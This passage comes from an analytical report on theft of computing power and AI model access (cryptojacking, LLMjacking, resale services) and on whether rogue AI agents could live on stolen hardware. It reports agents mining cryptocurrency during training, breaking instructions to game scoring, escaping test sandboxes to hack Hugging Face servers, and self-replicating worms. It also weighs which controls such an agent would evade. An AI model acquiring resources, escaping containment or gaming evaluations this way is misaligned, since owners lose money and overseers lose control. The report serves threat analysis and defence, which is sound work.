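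A rogue agent that runs itself on stolen computing power would have nothing to cash out, so it would not need a pool, wallet or exchange. Even perfectly enforced bans and delistings would not affect it, nor would a fall in the price of Monero or a new mining algorithm. Investigators would also lose their best measure of the problem, which is payments from mining pools.

Other controls apply to the computing itself. The table compares them for a miner and for the two ways an agent could run.

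| Control | Monero miner | Agent with an open-weight model on a hijacked machine | Agent using a closed model through a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool bans and delistings | Reduce income, often briefly | No effect | No effect |
| Withholding the weights | Irrelevant | Too late once the developer has published them | Keeps the model on the servers of its developer and cloud providers |
| Cancelling stolen credentials | Stops new cloud machines | Stops new cloud machines | Stops the agent until it finds another key |
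| Shutdown by a hosting company | Stops the machine | Stops the machine | Stops the agent's own program, which can restart on almost any computer |
| Limiting a server's outgoing connections | Cuts the miner off from its pool | Blocks the download of weights and much of the agent's work | Little effect if the agent runs elsewhere |
| Scarcity of accelerators | Little effect | Rules out most machines for large models | No effect, because the provider supplies them |

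A closed model's developer is the closest equivalent to the spammers' banks. If it recognised the agent, it could refuse every copy at once, whichever stolen keys they used. The copies couldn't switch to another supplier of the same model, as a miner switches pools, because only the developer and its cloud partners run it. They could call a different company's model, but it might be less capable or behave differently. Recognising the agent would be the difficult part, because its requests could look much like those of the customer whose key it had stolen.

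With an open-weight model there is no such company. A website that distributes the weights can remove them, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Defenders would have to find the agent machine by machine, unless its copies all depended on one server for instructions or storage. In that case, police might be able to take over the server, as the French Gendarmerie did with the server that controlled the Retadup worm.

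Hosting companies vary as much as mining pools do in how they respond. Cloudflare and Choopa acted quickly against the Adylkuzz botnet, while the company that hosted Smominru's command servers never answered. But a shutdown by the host achieves more than a pool ban, because it takes away the computing as well as the income.

Network blocking would need a different approach, because an agent has no fixed destination to block, whereas a miner connects to a mining pool. A company could allow its AI servers to contact only approved addresses. This would stop many miners too, and would suit a server that does one predictable job. The list of approved addresses would be much harder to maintain for a developer's machine, which downloads software and models from many places.

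Limiting access to hardware is the control most likely to hold back an agent trying to run a large model. An agent that loses eight data-centre accelerators has to find eight more, whereas a thief can replace a lost wallet for free. Cloud providers can also refuse to supply accelerators, and many new accounts have no quota for them. However, the agent could still use accelerators that companies have themselves exposed to the internet, since this doesn't require a provider's approval.

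### When an agent would still need money

Payment controls may still matter for rogue agents. An agent might want to buy things that it can't easily steal, such as a domain name or an account on a paid service. It might also prefer to rent machines legally, because a paying customer can keep them indefinitely. The intruder who hijacked Azure accounts in 2025 kept each machine for two days at most.

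How much these obstacles would matter depends on the size of the purchase. A domain name costs a few dollars, about what one hijacked desktop could mine in a week at June 2026 prices, and no pool would notice a miner that small. Renting eight H200 accelerators at the assumed $4 an hour each costs $768 a day, which would take about 1,600 hijacked desktops. At that size the agent would face the same bans as any other mining botnet. It would then have to find a compute provider that accepts Monero, or an exchange that still trades it.

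An agent that rents computing would also have to get past the cloud provider's checks on new customers. Those checks aren't very reliable, since Ho Jun Jia used stolen identities to obtain $5.4 million worth of cloud services. They would probably still hinder such an agent more than anything a mining pool could do. An agent that used only stolen machines would avoid the checks too.

### Which thieves need to be paid

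The argument about direct use applies to anyone who wants the computing more than the money, which includes many people as well as rogue agents. The Azure intruder used stolen machines to guess passwords, which required no mining pool. Someone banned by an AI company could run a model on a stolen server and keep the output.

Cryptojackers depend on payments that others can block, and other criminals who steal computing avoid this only in part. A fraudster can use a stolen model to write messages without paying or charging anyone for it, but the victims still have to send money, and banks and exchanges can intervene at that point. The agent that Symantec described in October 2026 used hijacked models directly, but it also mined cryptocurrency, and mining pools could refuse that work.

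Criminals who resell access to stolen models depend most on payments, because they have to collect from many customers. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) studied VDOS, a similar business selling attacks that knock websites offline. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, VDOS switched to Bitcoin. Its leaked database, covering July 2014 to July 2016, showed that customers who had paid through regulated services were unlikely to make the switch. A reseller of model access could lose its more casual customers in the same way. However, buying cryptocurrency has become much easier since 2016, and customers who already hold some would have little reason to leave.

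## Theft of access to AI models

Criminals who resell access to AI models need a constant supply of it. They get it by stealing credentials for hosted models or by finding exposed endpoints that require no password. Sysdig, the security company that described this kind of theft in May 2024, has since called it "the new cryptomining".

### Two ways in

Software sends prompts to a hosted model through an API (application programming interface) and identifies itself with an API key. Developers sometimes leave these keys in public code or inside the apps they publish, and thieves search for them there. But in the cases Google's investigators handled in 2026, thieves most often started with a stolen cloud credential, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Such a credential can be more useful to a thief than a single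 API key. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, says that a thief with a privileged developer's account can create new keys, remove spending limits and switch off usage alerts.

A company can be a victim even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Google's cases, the thieves switched on AI services that the company had never activated, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). Cloud customers normally have to request access to a hosted model, but in *LLMjacking*, Sysdig's first report on the subject, Brucato (2024) considers this a small obstacle because providers approve some requests automatically and ask only for a short form for others. Quotas are a much bigger obstacle for a thief who wants GPU machines.

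Many exposed endpoints run Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a new installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But Ollama doesn't require a password, so if the owner opens it to the internet, anyone can use it. Strangers can also load other models onto the server.

Some exposed servers also give access to hosted models. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a scan of about 4,500 servers running eleven kinds of AI software. About 24% of those running one program, LocalAI, passed requests on to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the owner's working keys. A thief who finds such a server can run up charges on a key without seeing it. The security company Rapid7 scanned for open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found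 that 79% listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. Strangers could use these models at the owner's expense if the owner had signed in, but Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many owners had.

### Finding, testing and reselling

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) gives the clearest description of the trade. Pillar Security, where Cohen and Fogel work, set up decoy servers that looked like unprotected AI systems and recorded about 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026.

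The operation has three parts. Bots search the internet for open model servers. Two to eight hours after a scan, computers linked to the website silver.inc check which models the servers offer and how good their answers are. Silver.inc then sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency. Cohen and Fogel couldn't tell whether the people behind silver.inc run the bots or read results published by public scanning services.

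Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several attackers, not only to this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign to find servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases.

Most visitors to an open model server don't run the model. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses. About three quarters of the requests only asked which models and software versions the server had. Only 630 addresses, about 6%, tried to use a model without permission. They sent about 25,000 requests, many of which were tests, including the same multiplication problem sent 6,408 times by a single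 client.

Sellers in this market have reason to test the models they find, because a server may not run the model it lists. Visitors to Vectoral's decoys asked the model for its real name and gave it a riddle about sheep, changing the numbers each time so that a prepared answer would fail. Rapid7 found 1,190 Ollama servers that listed GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, which are closed models that nobody can download. The servers were probably running small models that someone had renamed. Unit 42 warns that resellers may also deceive buyers by sending their prompts to a weaker model than the one advertised.

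Different groups also handle different parts of the trade in stolen credentials. Google found one group breaking into companies and another running what it calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. Unit 42 calls similar services "transfer stations" and finds many advertised on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. The customer sends a prompt with a key issued by the seller, and the transfer station forwards the prompt with one of the real keys in its pool, returns the answer and deducts the cost from the customer's credit. Customers never see the stolen keys, so the operator can replace one without telling them.

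### How many servers are exposed

Counts of exposed model servers differ by more than a factor of twenty.

| Who counted | Date | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne and Censys | Before June 2026 | Ollama servers | Over 175,000 |
| Mysterium VPN | September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

Fishbein cites the first figure. The second comes from *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), which also reports that only 2% of those endpoints required visitors to log in.

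Censys (2026), which scans the whole internet, found 63% more exposed AI infrastructure than nine months earlier, so owners can't have closed most of these servers within a few months. The surveys probably used different methods. A survey that counts every address recorded over several months can overcount, as the botnet sinkholes did, while a scan on a single day misses servers that are switched off at the time. The smallest figure is therefore the safest estimate of how many Ollama servers a thief could have used on a given day, and the largest may be closer to how many were open at some point.

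Strangers had left traces on 4,209 (54.8%) of the 7,675 servers Rapid7 examined. The most common traces, found on 3,091 servers, were entries that someone had added to the model list as markers. On 1,817 servers, someone had made the server load a model from a bare IP address, which let whoever ran that address know that the server accepted commands from strangers and could make outside connections. These traces show that somebody tested the servers, but not that anyone went on to use them.

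The hardware behind exposed endpoints varies widely. In Fishbein's scan, the open servers running ComfyUI, an image-generation program, had 4.3 terabytes of GPU memory in total, spread over many machines. Some had gaming cards and others had data-centre processors.

### From a worst-case estimate to real bills

In May 2024 Brucato estimated that stolen model access could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. The figure was a worst case and not a bill. AWS then let customers process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2, a model made by Anthropic. A thousand tokens of input cost $0.008 and a thousand tokens of output cost $0.024, so Brucato used the midpoint of $0.016. For a thief who used the whole quota all day in four regions, the sum is

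500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

The midpoint is too high for most uses, because input is usually longer than output. If 90% of the tokens were input, the same theft would cost the victim about $27,600 a day. The estimate also assumes enough demand to use the full quota around the clock. In the attack that prompted the estimate, the thieves were checking which of ten AI services their stolen credentials worked on.

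According to CyberInsider, Sysdig later raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for thieves who used a more expensive model. The use it could observe was far smaller. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* counts just over two billion tokens across all the resale relays the company could watch, less than the 2.9 billion that a thief who filled Brucato's quotas would use in one day. At Claude 2's average price, two billion tokens would have cost the owners of the keys about $32,000, though Sysdig could watch the relays only part of the time.

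By 2026, victims' actual charges had reached the levels estimated earlier. On 2 November, Google published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by its Threat Intelligence Group and its security consultancy, Mandiant, which had investigated several such thefts that year. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Some were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and for some the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves.

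In one case, a thief sent over half a million requests to AI models within eight hours, and the victim's costs came to nearly $1 million. The thief supplied a resale service called Jet Night, which offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month and promises access to the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026). Google's researchers believe that Jet Night could not make a profit at its price without stolen keys.

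If those calls caused the whole bill, each cost almost $2, which is high but possible. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, $2 pays for 200,000 tokens, about as much text as a coding agent might send when it works on a large program. But Unit 42 found that transfer stations can make tens of millions of calls a day at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, or less than ten cents per call. At that rate, 500,000 calls would cost less than $50,000. Either Jet Night's customers sent unusually long prompts to expensive models, or the million dollars built up over more than those eight hours.

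Unit 42 has also seen nearly $1 million in charges from a stolen key. In its cases, thieves found accidentally exposed credentials and connected them to a transfer station within minutes. Both sets of cases come from companies that lost enough to call in outside investigators, so they show how large the losses can get rather than what is typical.

### Spikes, outages and customers

Google's researchers say stolen model access can produce large bills within hours, whereas cryptojacking uses up a victim's resources gradually. This contrast holds for a miner on an office computer or on a server the victim already rents, but less so for hijacked cloud accounts. In AWS's case from November 2025, the thief had miners running within ten minutes.

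Even there, a miner has to start machines and soon reaches the account's quota. Someone who steals model access needs no machines, and many AI companies don't limit how many tokens a customer can use. Unit 42 explains that these companies bill for usage at the end of the cycle, so the victim may learn of the theft only after most of the money has been spent. Where quotas do apply, a thief who uses them up also locks out the owner. The operators of the resale service newapi.pro drained a victim's quotas to serve their own paying customers.

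The supply can also stop suddenly. Once the owner or the AI company revokes a key, every call using it fails, while a miner on an infected office computer keeps running even if the password used to break in is changed. Jet Night has announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google's researchers attribute them to victims who discovered the break-in and revoked their keys. Resellers therefore need a stock of replacement keys. One thief tried to avoid losing access by creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

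Unlike a miner, a reseller also has to keep customers. Many of these customers are developers who want a lower price or who live where the AI companies don't sell. Unit 42 says foreign states can also use transfer stations to collect answers from leading models and use them to train their own. CyberInsider mentions buyers who want to get around bans and sanctions. Stolen access also benefits users whose requests would get an account closed, because it puts the victim's account at risk instead of theirs.

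### What the reseller earns

Silver.inc's prices allow a rough estimate of the loss ratio. If customers pay a fraction p of the normal price, and the thief manages to sell a fraction s of the stolen tokens, the ratio is

1 ÷ (p × s)

This assumes that the victim pays the full list price, that the reseller's discount is taken off that price, and that income means revenue before costs such as paying whoever stole the keys. At discounts of 40% and 60%, customers pay 60 or 40 cents for tokens that cost the victim a dollar. If the thieves sell all the tokens, the victim loses 1.7 to 2.5 times what the thieves take in. If the thieves use half the tokens for tests or for themselves, that ratio doubles.

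Jet Night's flat price makes its ratio depend on how much each subscriber uses.

| Case | Victim's cost | Thief's income | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver.inc, 40% discount | $1 | $0.60 | 1.7 |
| Silver.inc, 60% discount | $1 | $0.40 | 2.5 |
| Jet Night, subscriber who uses $100 to $250 worth a month | $100 to $250 | $60 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| Jet Night, subscriber who uses $1,000 worth a month | $1,000 | $60 | 17 |
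| TeamTNT's Monero mining, for comparison | $430,000 | $8,100 | 53 |

The heavy user in the fourth row is quite realistic, because an unlimited plan attracts people who intend to use it a lot. A bill of $1 million equals the monthly fees of about 16,700 subscribers. If the usage behind that bill served only 1,000 people for a month, they would have paid Jet Night $60,000.

Reselling stolen inference still earns much more than mining on hijacked cloud machines. From $1 million worth of stolen computing, a miner would earn about $19,000 at TeamTNT's ratio, while a reseller would earn between $400,000 and $600,000 at silver.inc's prices, if there were enough buyers. Even $400,000 is about what all the world's mining malware earns in 47 days, at Monero's price in late November 2026 and the 4.4% share assumed earlier.

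The ratio is different for an exposed server that its owner has bought, because the owner pays only for the electricity. Suppose a server with eight H200s draws ten kilowatts, electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and the thief sells the server's output for half of the $32 an hour that the machine would cost to rent. The theft costs the owner $1 an hour and earns the thief $16, for a ratio of about 0.06. If the owner needed the machine and had to rent another, the ratio would rise to about two.

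### Why agents are natural customers

A person who types questions needs only a cheap subscription. An agent uses far more because it sends its growing transcript back to the model at every step. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, sending a 100,000-token transcript costs 50 cents, so an agent would use up the price of a month at Jet Night in 120 steps. AI companies often charge much less for text they have just processed. With a 90% discount, the agent would use up the month's price in 1,200 steps, or ten hours at one step every 30 seconds, and the victim would pay for its use over the other 29 days.

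Agents can also work well with an unreliable supplier. A relay accepts the same kind of request as the real service, so an agent can switch between them by changing an address and a key. If a key stops working in the middle of a job, an agent can wait and resume from its saved transcript, so the interruption is less of a problem than it would be for a person.

Some criminals have already connected their tools to AI models in this way. Fishbein describes malware that, while running, asks a model for commands suited to the infected computer. Markovic reported that the agent Symantec found in October 2026 was built to use hijacked models. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to combine agents with stolen access, and warns in Sugue's article of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

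Free services limit the demand for stolen access, at least for weaker models. Fishbein lists several companies that require only an email address for free access, and Mistral gives a billion free tokens a month to anyone with a verified phone number. A billion tokens is half the total that Sysdig saw pass through the resale relays it observed. Stolen keys appeal mainly to people who want the most capable models or more tokens than the free plans allow.

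### Who can see the theft

The company that runs a hosted model receives every request a thief makes and can refuse further ones. Fishbein collected 647 API keys from files uploaded to VirusTotal, the malware-checking service, and found that about 99.5% no longer worked. Fishbein thinks AI companies probably search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them. The result is weak evidence about freshly stolen keys, because many of the files were old and the keys' owners had had plenty of time to replace them. The million-dollar bills show that a newly stolen key can keep working long enough to do a lot of damage.

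Detecting the theft is harder than stopping it. A sudden jump to 17 calls a second at a company that never used AI is easy to spot, but a reseller can spread its customers over many keys so that the traffic on each looks fairly normal. The victim may also have no record of what the thieves asked. Brucato found that AWS's standard activity log omits prompts and answers, so customers have to turn on a separate setting to record them. The thieves checked that setting before using an account, and the relay software that Sysdig linked to the attack rejects AWS keys if this logging is on.

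Only the owner of an exposed private server that runs an open-weight model can notice the theft. Fishbein believes that owners usually don't, and so considers these servers the most durable source of free inference. On a server that staff normally use, a stranger's requests look much like theirs. Some of the markers that strangers left on Ollama servers in June 2026 were still there when Rapid7 looked in November.

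## AI agents that take computing power

Some strangers who find an open model server connect an AI agent to it, and the agent uses the owner's hardware to do whatever its operator wants. In these cases a person decides to steal the computing power. Researchers have built agents that take over the machines their own models run on, and AI developers have caught agents taking computing power that nobody told them to take. Evidence that an agent can take computing power doesn't by itself show that it would do so unasked, or that it could keep the machines once their owners started looking for it.

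### Attack tools on other people's model servers

On 12 June 2026, someone using a residential internet provider in Hyderabad, India, connected an automated attack tool to an open Ollama server that the security company Sysdig could watch. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how the tool examined a target, picked out known flaws and tried to break in, while the model on the hijacked server decided what to do at each stage. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and three more sessions two days later lasted about six and a half hours in total.

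The operator mainly gained free inference. The tool called a model hundreds of times in each attack, and an open server has no quota and is free to use. The tool requested seven models by name, including three from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an Ollama server can't run. Clark concludes that the operator had simply pointed the tool at a free server instead of a paid service.

Sysdig saw no victim other than the server's owner. All the targets were on private networks, and some were practice applications that the operator had set up. The operator was still writing the tool during the first session, adding stages and revising old ones. Clark considers the tool's purpose unclear and possibly legitimate, although taking the computing power was not legitimate. The case is good evidence that people will steal inference to run agents, but weak evidence about how well those agents work against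 real targets.

Zenity Labs, the research group of security company Zenity, caught three more operators on its decoy servers between March and May 2026. One sent the instructions for Strix, an agent that searches for security holes, and aimed it at a French auction site. Repeated orders to try again suggest that a person was steering the agent. Zenity blocked the attack before it could run. Another operator gave the model descriptions of 150 attack tools but no target. A third connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing work, and sent little more than greetings. That operator accidentally revealed a GitHub user name, which led Zenity to an anonymous account that probably belonged to the same person.

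The Strix instructions show how much inference such an agent can use. They were 140,000 characters long, or about 35,000 tokens at four characters per token, and required at least 2,000 steps. The agent has to resend them at every step, so 2,000 steps would use 70 million tokens, not counting any information it gathered along the way. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, that would cost $350, or about $35 with the 90% discount for repeated text.

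A thief pays nothing for computing power but may not find a server with enough memory to run an agent. The seven-billion-parameter model from the first section would need 14 gigabytes for its weights and another 17.5 for the cache of the Strix instructions alone, which is more than many gaming cards have. Models with more compact caches would need less.

The agent that Symantec described in October 2026 should need much less steering. Its instructions allow it up to 100,000 actions on hijacked models, and its jobs include installing Monero miners. At one action every 30 seconds, it could work for almost five weeks. Symantec captured the instructions with a decoy that did not carry out the agent's commands, so they show only what the attackers designed it to do. The design makes economic sense because many of the machines an agent can break into are too weak to run its model but can still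 mine.

In the Sysdig and Zenity cases, each operator used the victim's server only to run the model. The rest of the agent, including its tools and its record of the work, stayed with the operator. An owner who closed the server would have stopped the agent only until the operator found another server. But the agent depended on the operator to find it, so these cases don't show whether an agent could keep itself running on its own.

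### A worm that carries its own model

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, built and tested a worm that needs no operator once it has started. The worm is an AI agent that uses an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. It examines a machine, finds a way in and copies itself there. If the new machine has a GPU, the worm also installs the model. Copies on weaker machines, including small connected devices, send their model queries to the machines with GPUs.

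This arrangement leaves no AI company that could refuse the worm's requests and no central server that police could take over.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines in which they had planted common security flaws. On average it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Some runs reached a seventh generation of copies. The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws identified.

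The worm failed more often at breaking into machines than at copying itself to them. It failed to exploit about a quarter of the flaws it had found, but it copied itself to about 88% of the machines it had broken into. It also spread slowly compared with older worms. It gained about three machines a day, while Smominru infected 4,700 a day in August 2019. However, Smominru had tens of thousands of machines to spread from and the whole internet to search.

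A single patch doesn't stop the AI worm. Smominru, by contrast, relied on a few fixed methods, so a machine without those weaknesses was safe from it. Guan and colleagues saw their worm try a different attack when one failed. It also read published security warnings during the run and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Human attackers already install miners within about two days of such a warning, and an AI worm could do the same without waiting for anyone to write the attack.

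The results also weaken the earlier argument that a worm like Smominru would gather little useful hardware for an AI agent. Guan and colleagues' worm doesn't need a large model, and it can use weak machines to reach others. Earlier researchers had dismissed models of this size because they lose track of long tasks and repeat attacks that have already failed. Guan and colleagues think the models mostly lacked knowledge, not the ability to reason, so they wrote software that supplies the relevant facts at each step. An agent would need to have or be able to write such software.

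The experiment can't show how long the worm would last outside the laboratory. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help it hide and built in limits on its spread, so a criminal's version might last longer. But they had also planted flaws throughout the network, whereas an agent on the internet would have to search through many machines it couldn't break into, and those attempts could alert somebody.

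Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, told AI agents to hack into vulnerable computers and copy themselves onto them. In May 2026 it reported that the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year.

A rise of that size matters because each new copy can make more copies. If each copy attacks n machines before somebody removes it, and a fraction p of the attacks produce a new copy, then each copy leaves n × p successors on average. The number of copies grows only if n × p is more than one. Each copy would therefore have to attack at least 17 machines at a success rate of 6%, but only two at 81%. Palisade chose weak targets, so the rate on the open internet would be far below 81%. These figures measure the growth in skill and can't predict how fast a real outbreak would spread.

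Both teams told their agents to spread. The experiments are therefore evidence that agents can do this, but they don't show whether an agent would do it without being told to.

### The ROME agent and unexplained mining

The best-known report of an AI agent mining cryptocurrency without being asked concerns ROME, a model trained by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident in a passage on safety. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good score. ROME was supposed to run its code only inside a sandbox.

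Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers that a team was using to train an AI agent. The violations included probing of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals in several training runs, so the team compared their times with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

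According to the team, logs from those episodes show that the agent started the actions that led to the traffic. In one case, it opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic. The team also found that GPUs meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency. Neither the connection nor the mining was requested in any prompt or needed for the tasks.

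This is fairly strong evidence that the agent's actions caused the mining, but much weaker evidence about why. The team's account of the incident leaves out the currency, the wallet, the amount mined and the task the agent was working on, and it doesn't quote any of the logs.

The agent may have tried mining by chance. Models learn about mining from public text and code, and an agent in training tries many different commands. But mining wouldn't have raised its score, so training wouldn't have directly reinforced the habit. The repeated alerts are therefore a little surprising, unless the model already tended to mine when reinforcement learning began.

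Alternatively, the agent may have run someone else's miner without recognising it. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and their programs often install further software. Criminals have previously hidden miners in shared software such as WordPress plugins. In that case, the logs would show the agent starting the mining program even if it had only meant to install a package. This explanation is conjecture, and it fits poorly with the team's statement that the agent acted "proactively". But the team evidently takes the general danger seriously, because it later planted malicious files and flawed packages in ROME's training tasks.

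The explanation that worries AI safety researchers is that the agent was gathering resources because resources help with almost any goal. The team describes the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of training, which fits this explanation. But an instrumental action serves some further goal, and it is hard to see what goal the mining served. It took computing power away from training, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent could have spent the coins.

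The wallet address would help distinguish between these explanations. If the coins went to a wallet already known from criminal malware, the agent had probably run a hidden miner. If the agent had created a new wallet and saved the private key somewhere outside the sandbox, the case that it was deliberately gathering resources would be much stronger.

The agent used only computing power that its developer had already assigned to the project. The firewall detected the mining because mining traffic is distinctive, while the training measurements gave no early warning. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a second copy of a model, the firewall might have had nothing to detect.

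### Agents that go beyond their limits to finish a task

The motive is clearer in a case involving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its task required it to use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through an account that it found had run out of credits. According to Wiblin, citing METR's risk report, the agent acknowledged the requirement in its reasoning but noted that the scoring would check only the final output. It then searched the internet for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead.

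The agent used a free service, so it broke its instructions but didn't steal anything. The case still shows an agent looking for computing power beyond its allowance. Wiblin considers such limits the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment, since developers usually give agents a budget and score them on whether they finish the task. The case doesn't show whether the agent would have used a stolen key if it had found one before the free service.

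As of its latest count, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 other cases of agents going beyond what their users wanted, of which 25 involve both overreach and deception. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), overreach includes acquiring or using resources that the agent wasn't meant to have. METR also counts breaking out of sandboxes and getting around safeguards, so not all 44 cases involve taking computing power.

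The collection can't show how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models, three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which makes the examples more relevant to ordinary use.

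METR found that agents facing hard tasks in early 2026 routinely overreached or deceived to finish them, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. There is therefore good evidence that agents will take what they need to finish a task, but none yet that they take computing power to keep themselves running.

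### The attack on Hugging Face

An agent can take over other people's machines even if its only goal is to finish its task. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that they had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

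The agents also took over a container that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal and used it to relay their traffic and run code during the attack. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had used login tokens they found on the internet to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had received impossible tasks, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scoring. About 700 agents took part. They sought access and information more than processing power, of which a relay needs very little.

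These agents came closer to being rogue than any others described here, because they acted against their developer's intentions on strangers' machines for several days. But OpenAI does not report that any agent moved its own model to a stolen machine. OpenAI ran the models throughout, so it could stop the agents by ending the tests. It ended the tests on 20 July and had stopped all use of the main model involved by 25 July.

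OpenAI could have acted earlier. On 27 June its monitoring detected suspicious scanning from one of these tests, but the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop it. The agents attacked Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI could cut off the model, but it didn't recognise that its own agents were behind the attack until a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

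### No confirmed case of an agent living on stolen computing

A rogue agent that sustained itself on stolen computing power would have to act without human direction and run its model on hardware it had taken. The table shows that no known case meets both conditions.

| Case | Who directed the taking | What the agent used | Where its model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tool that Sysdig watched | A human operator | An open model server | On that server |
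| Zenity Labs' three cases | Human operators | Decoy model servers | On the decoys, as far as the operators knew |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | Researchers | Machines in a closed test network | On captured machines with GPUs |
| ROME | Nobody, according to its developers | Its developers' GPUs | On its developers' servers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent, against its instructions | A free AI service | With its usual provider |
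| Agents in OpenAI's tests | The agents | Hugging Face's servers and a rented container | On hardware OpenAI was using |

A person had arranged it in each case where the model ran on someone else's machine. The agents that acted without being asked depended on a model run by their developer or its provider.

No confirmed public case appears to combine the two. METR says some of the incidents it collected approached what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, and warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse ones. METR judged in early 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents couldn't make such a deployment robust. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of assessments from August to October.

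Such an agent would be easier to notice if it got its inference from model servers left open to the internet, because it would probably reach a decoy sooner or later. Zenity Labs points out that a decoy's owner can read the agent's instructions, tools and conversation in every call. If the agent instead ran its own copy of an open-weight model on a hijacked machine, it would send nothing to a decoy, so only the machine's owner would be likely to notice it.

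Even researchers who captured an agent's instructions might not be able to tell that it was rogue. Criminals get arrested, lose interest or lose access to their own tools, and what they installed can keep running. An agent with a budget of 100,000 actions, or a worm that spreads without an operator, could go on stealing computing power after the person who started it had gone. It would then be outside anyone's control but still have the same goal, and researchers who found its instructions in a decoy would see the same text as when the criminal was in charge.

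## How large a population of AI agents stolen hardware could support

AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their developers' closed environments, but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still treats a full escape as hypothetical. Any figure for agents living on stolen hardware is therefore conjecture. The mining botnets at least show what kinds of machines thieves can collect and roughly how long they keep them, so an estimate can start from there:

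running agents = hijacked machines × share with a suitable accelerator × share of time available × agents per machine

A running agent here means one copy that has a model in memory, with room for its own conversation, and is working.

### A botnet of 500,000 machines

Suppose a rogue agent controlled 500,000 machines, about as many as Proofpoint counted for Smominru, and ran an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 7 gigabytes. If the cache for an agent's context takes 160 kilobytes per token, a 16-gigabyte gaming card could run one agent with a context of about 56,000 tokens, and a 24-gigabyte card could run two with about 53,000 tokens each. A card that reads its memory at 500 gigabytes a second could produce roughly 30 tokens a second for one agent with a full cache.

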